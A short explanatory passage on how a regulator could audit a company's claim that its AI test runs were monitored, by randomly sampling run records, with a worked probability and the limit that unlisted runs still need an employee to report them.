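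A regulator can check such a report by choosing some test runs at random and asking for their records. If a company had failed to monitor one run in five, a sample of 20 would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one unmonitored run. The regulator could have tested the two employees' claim this way without knowing that they had made it. It could not find runs that the company had left off its list, so it would still need an employee to report those.
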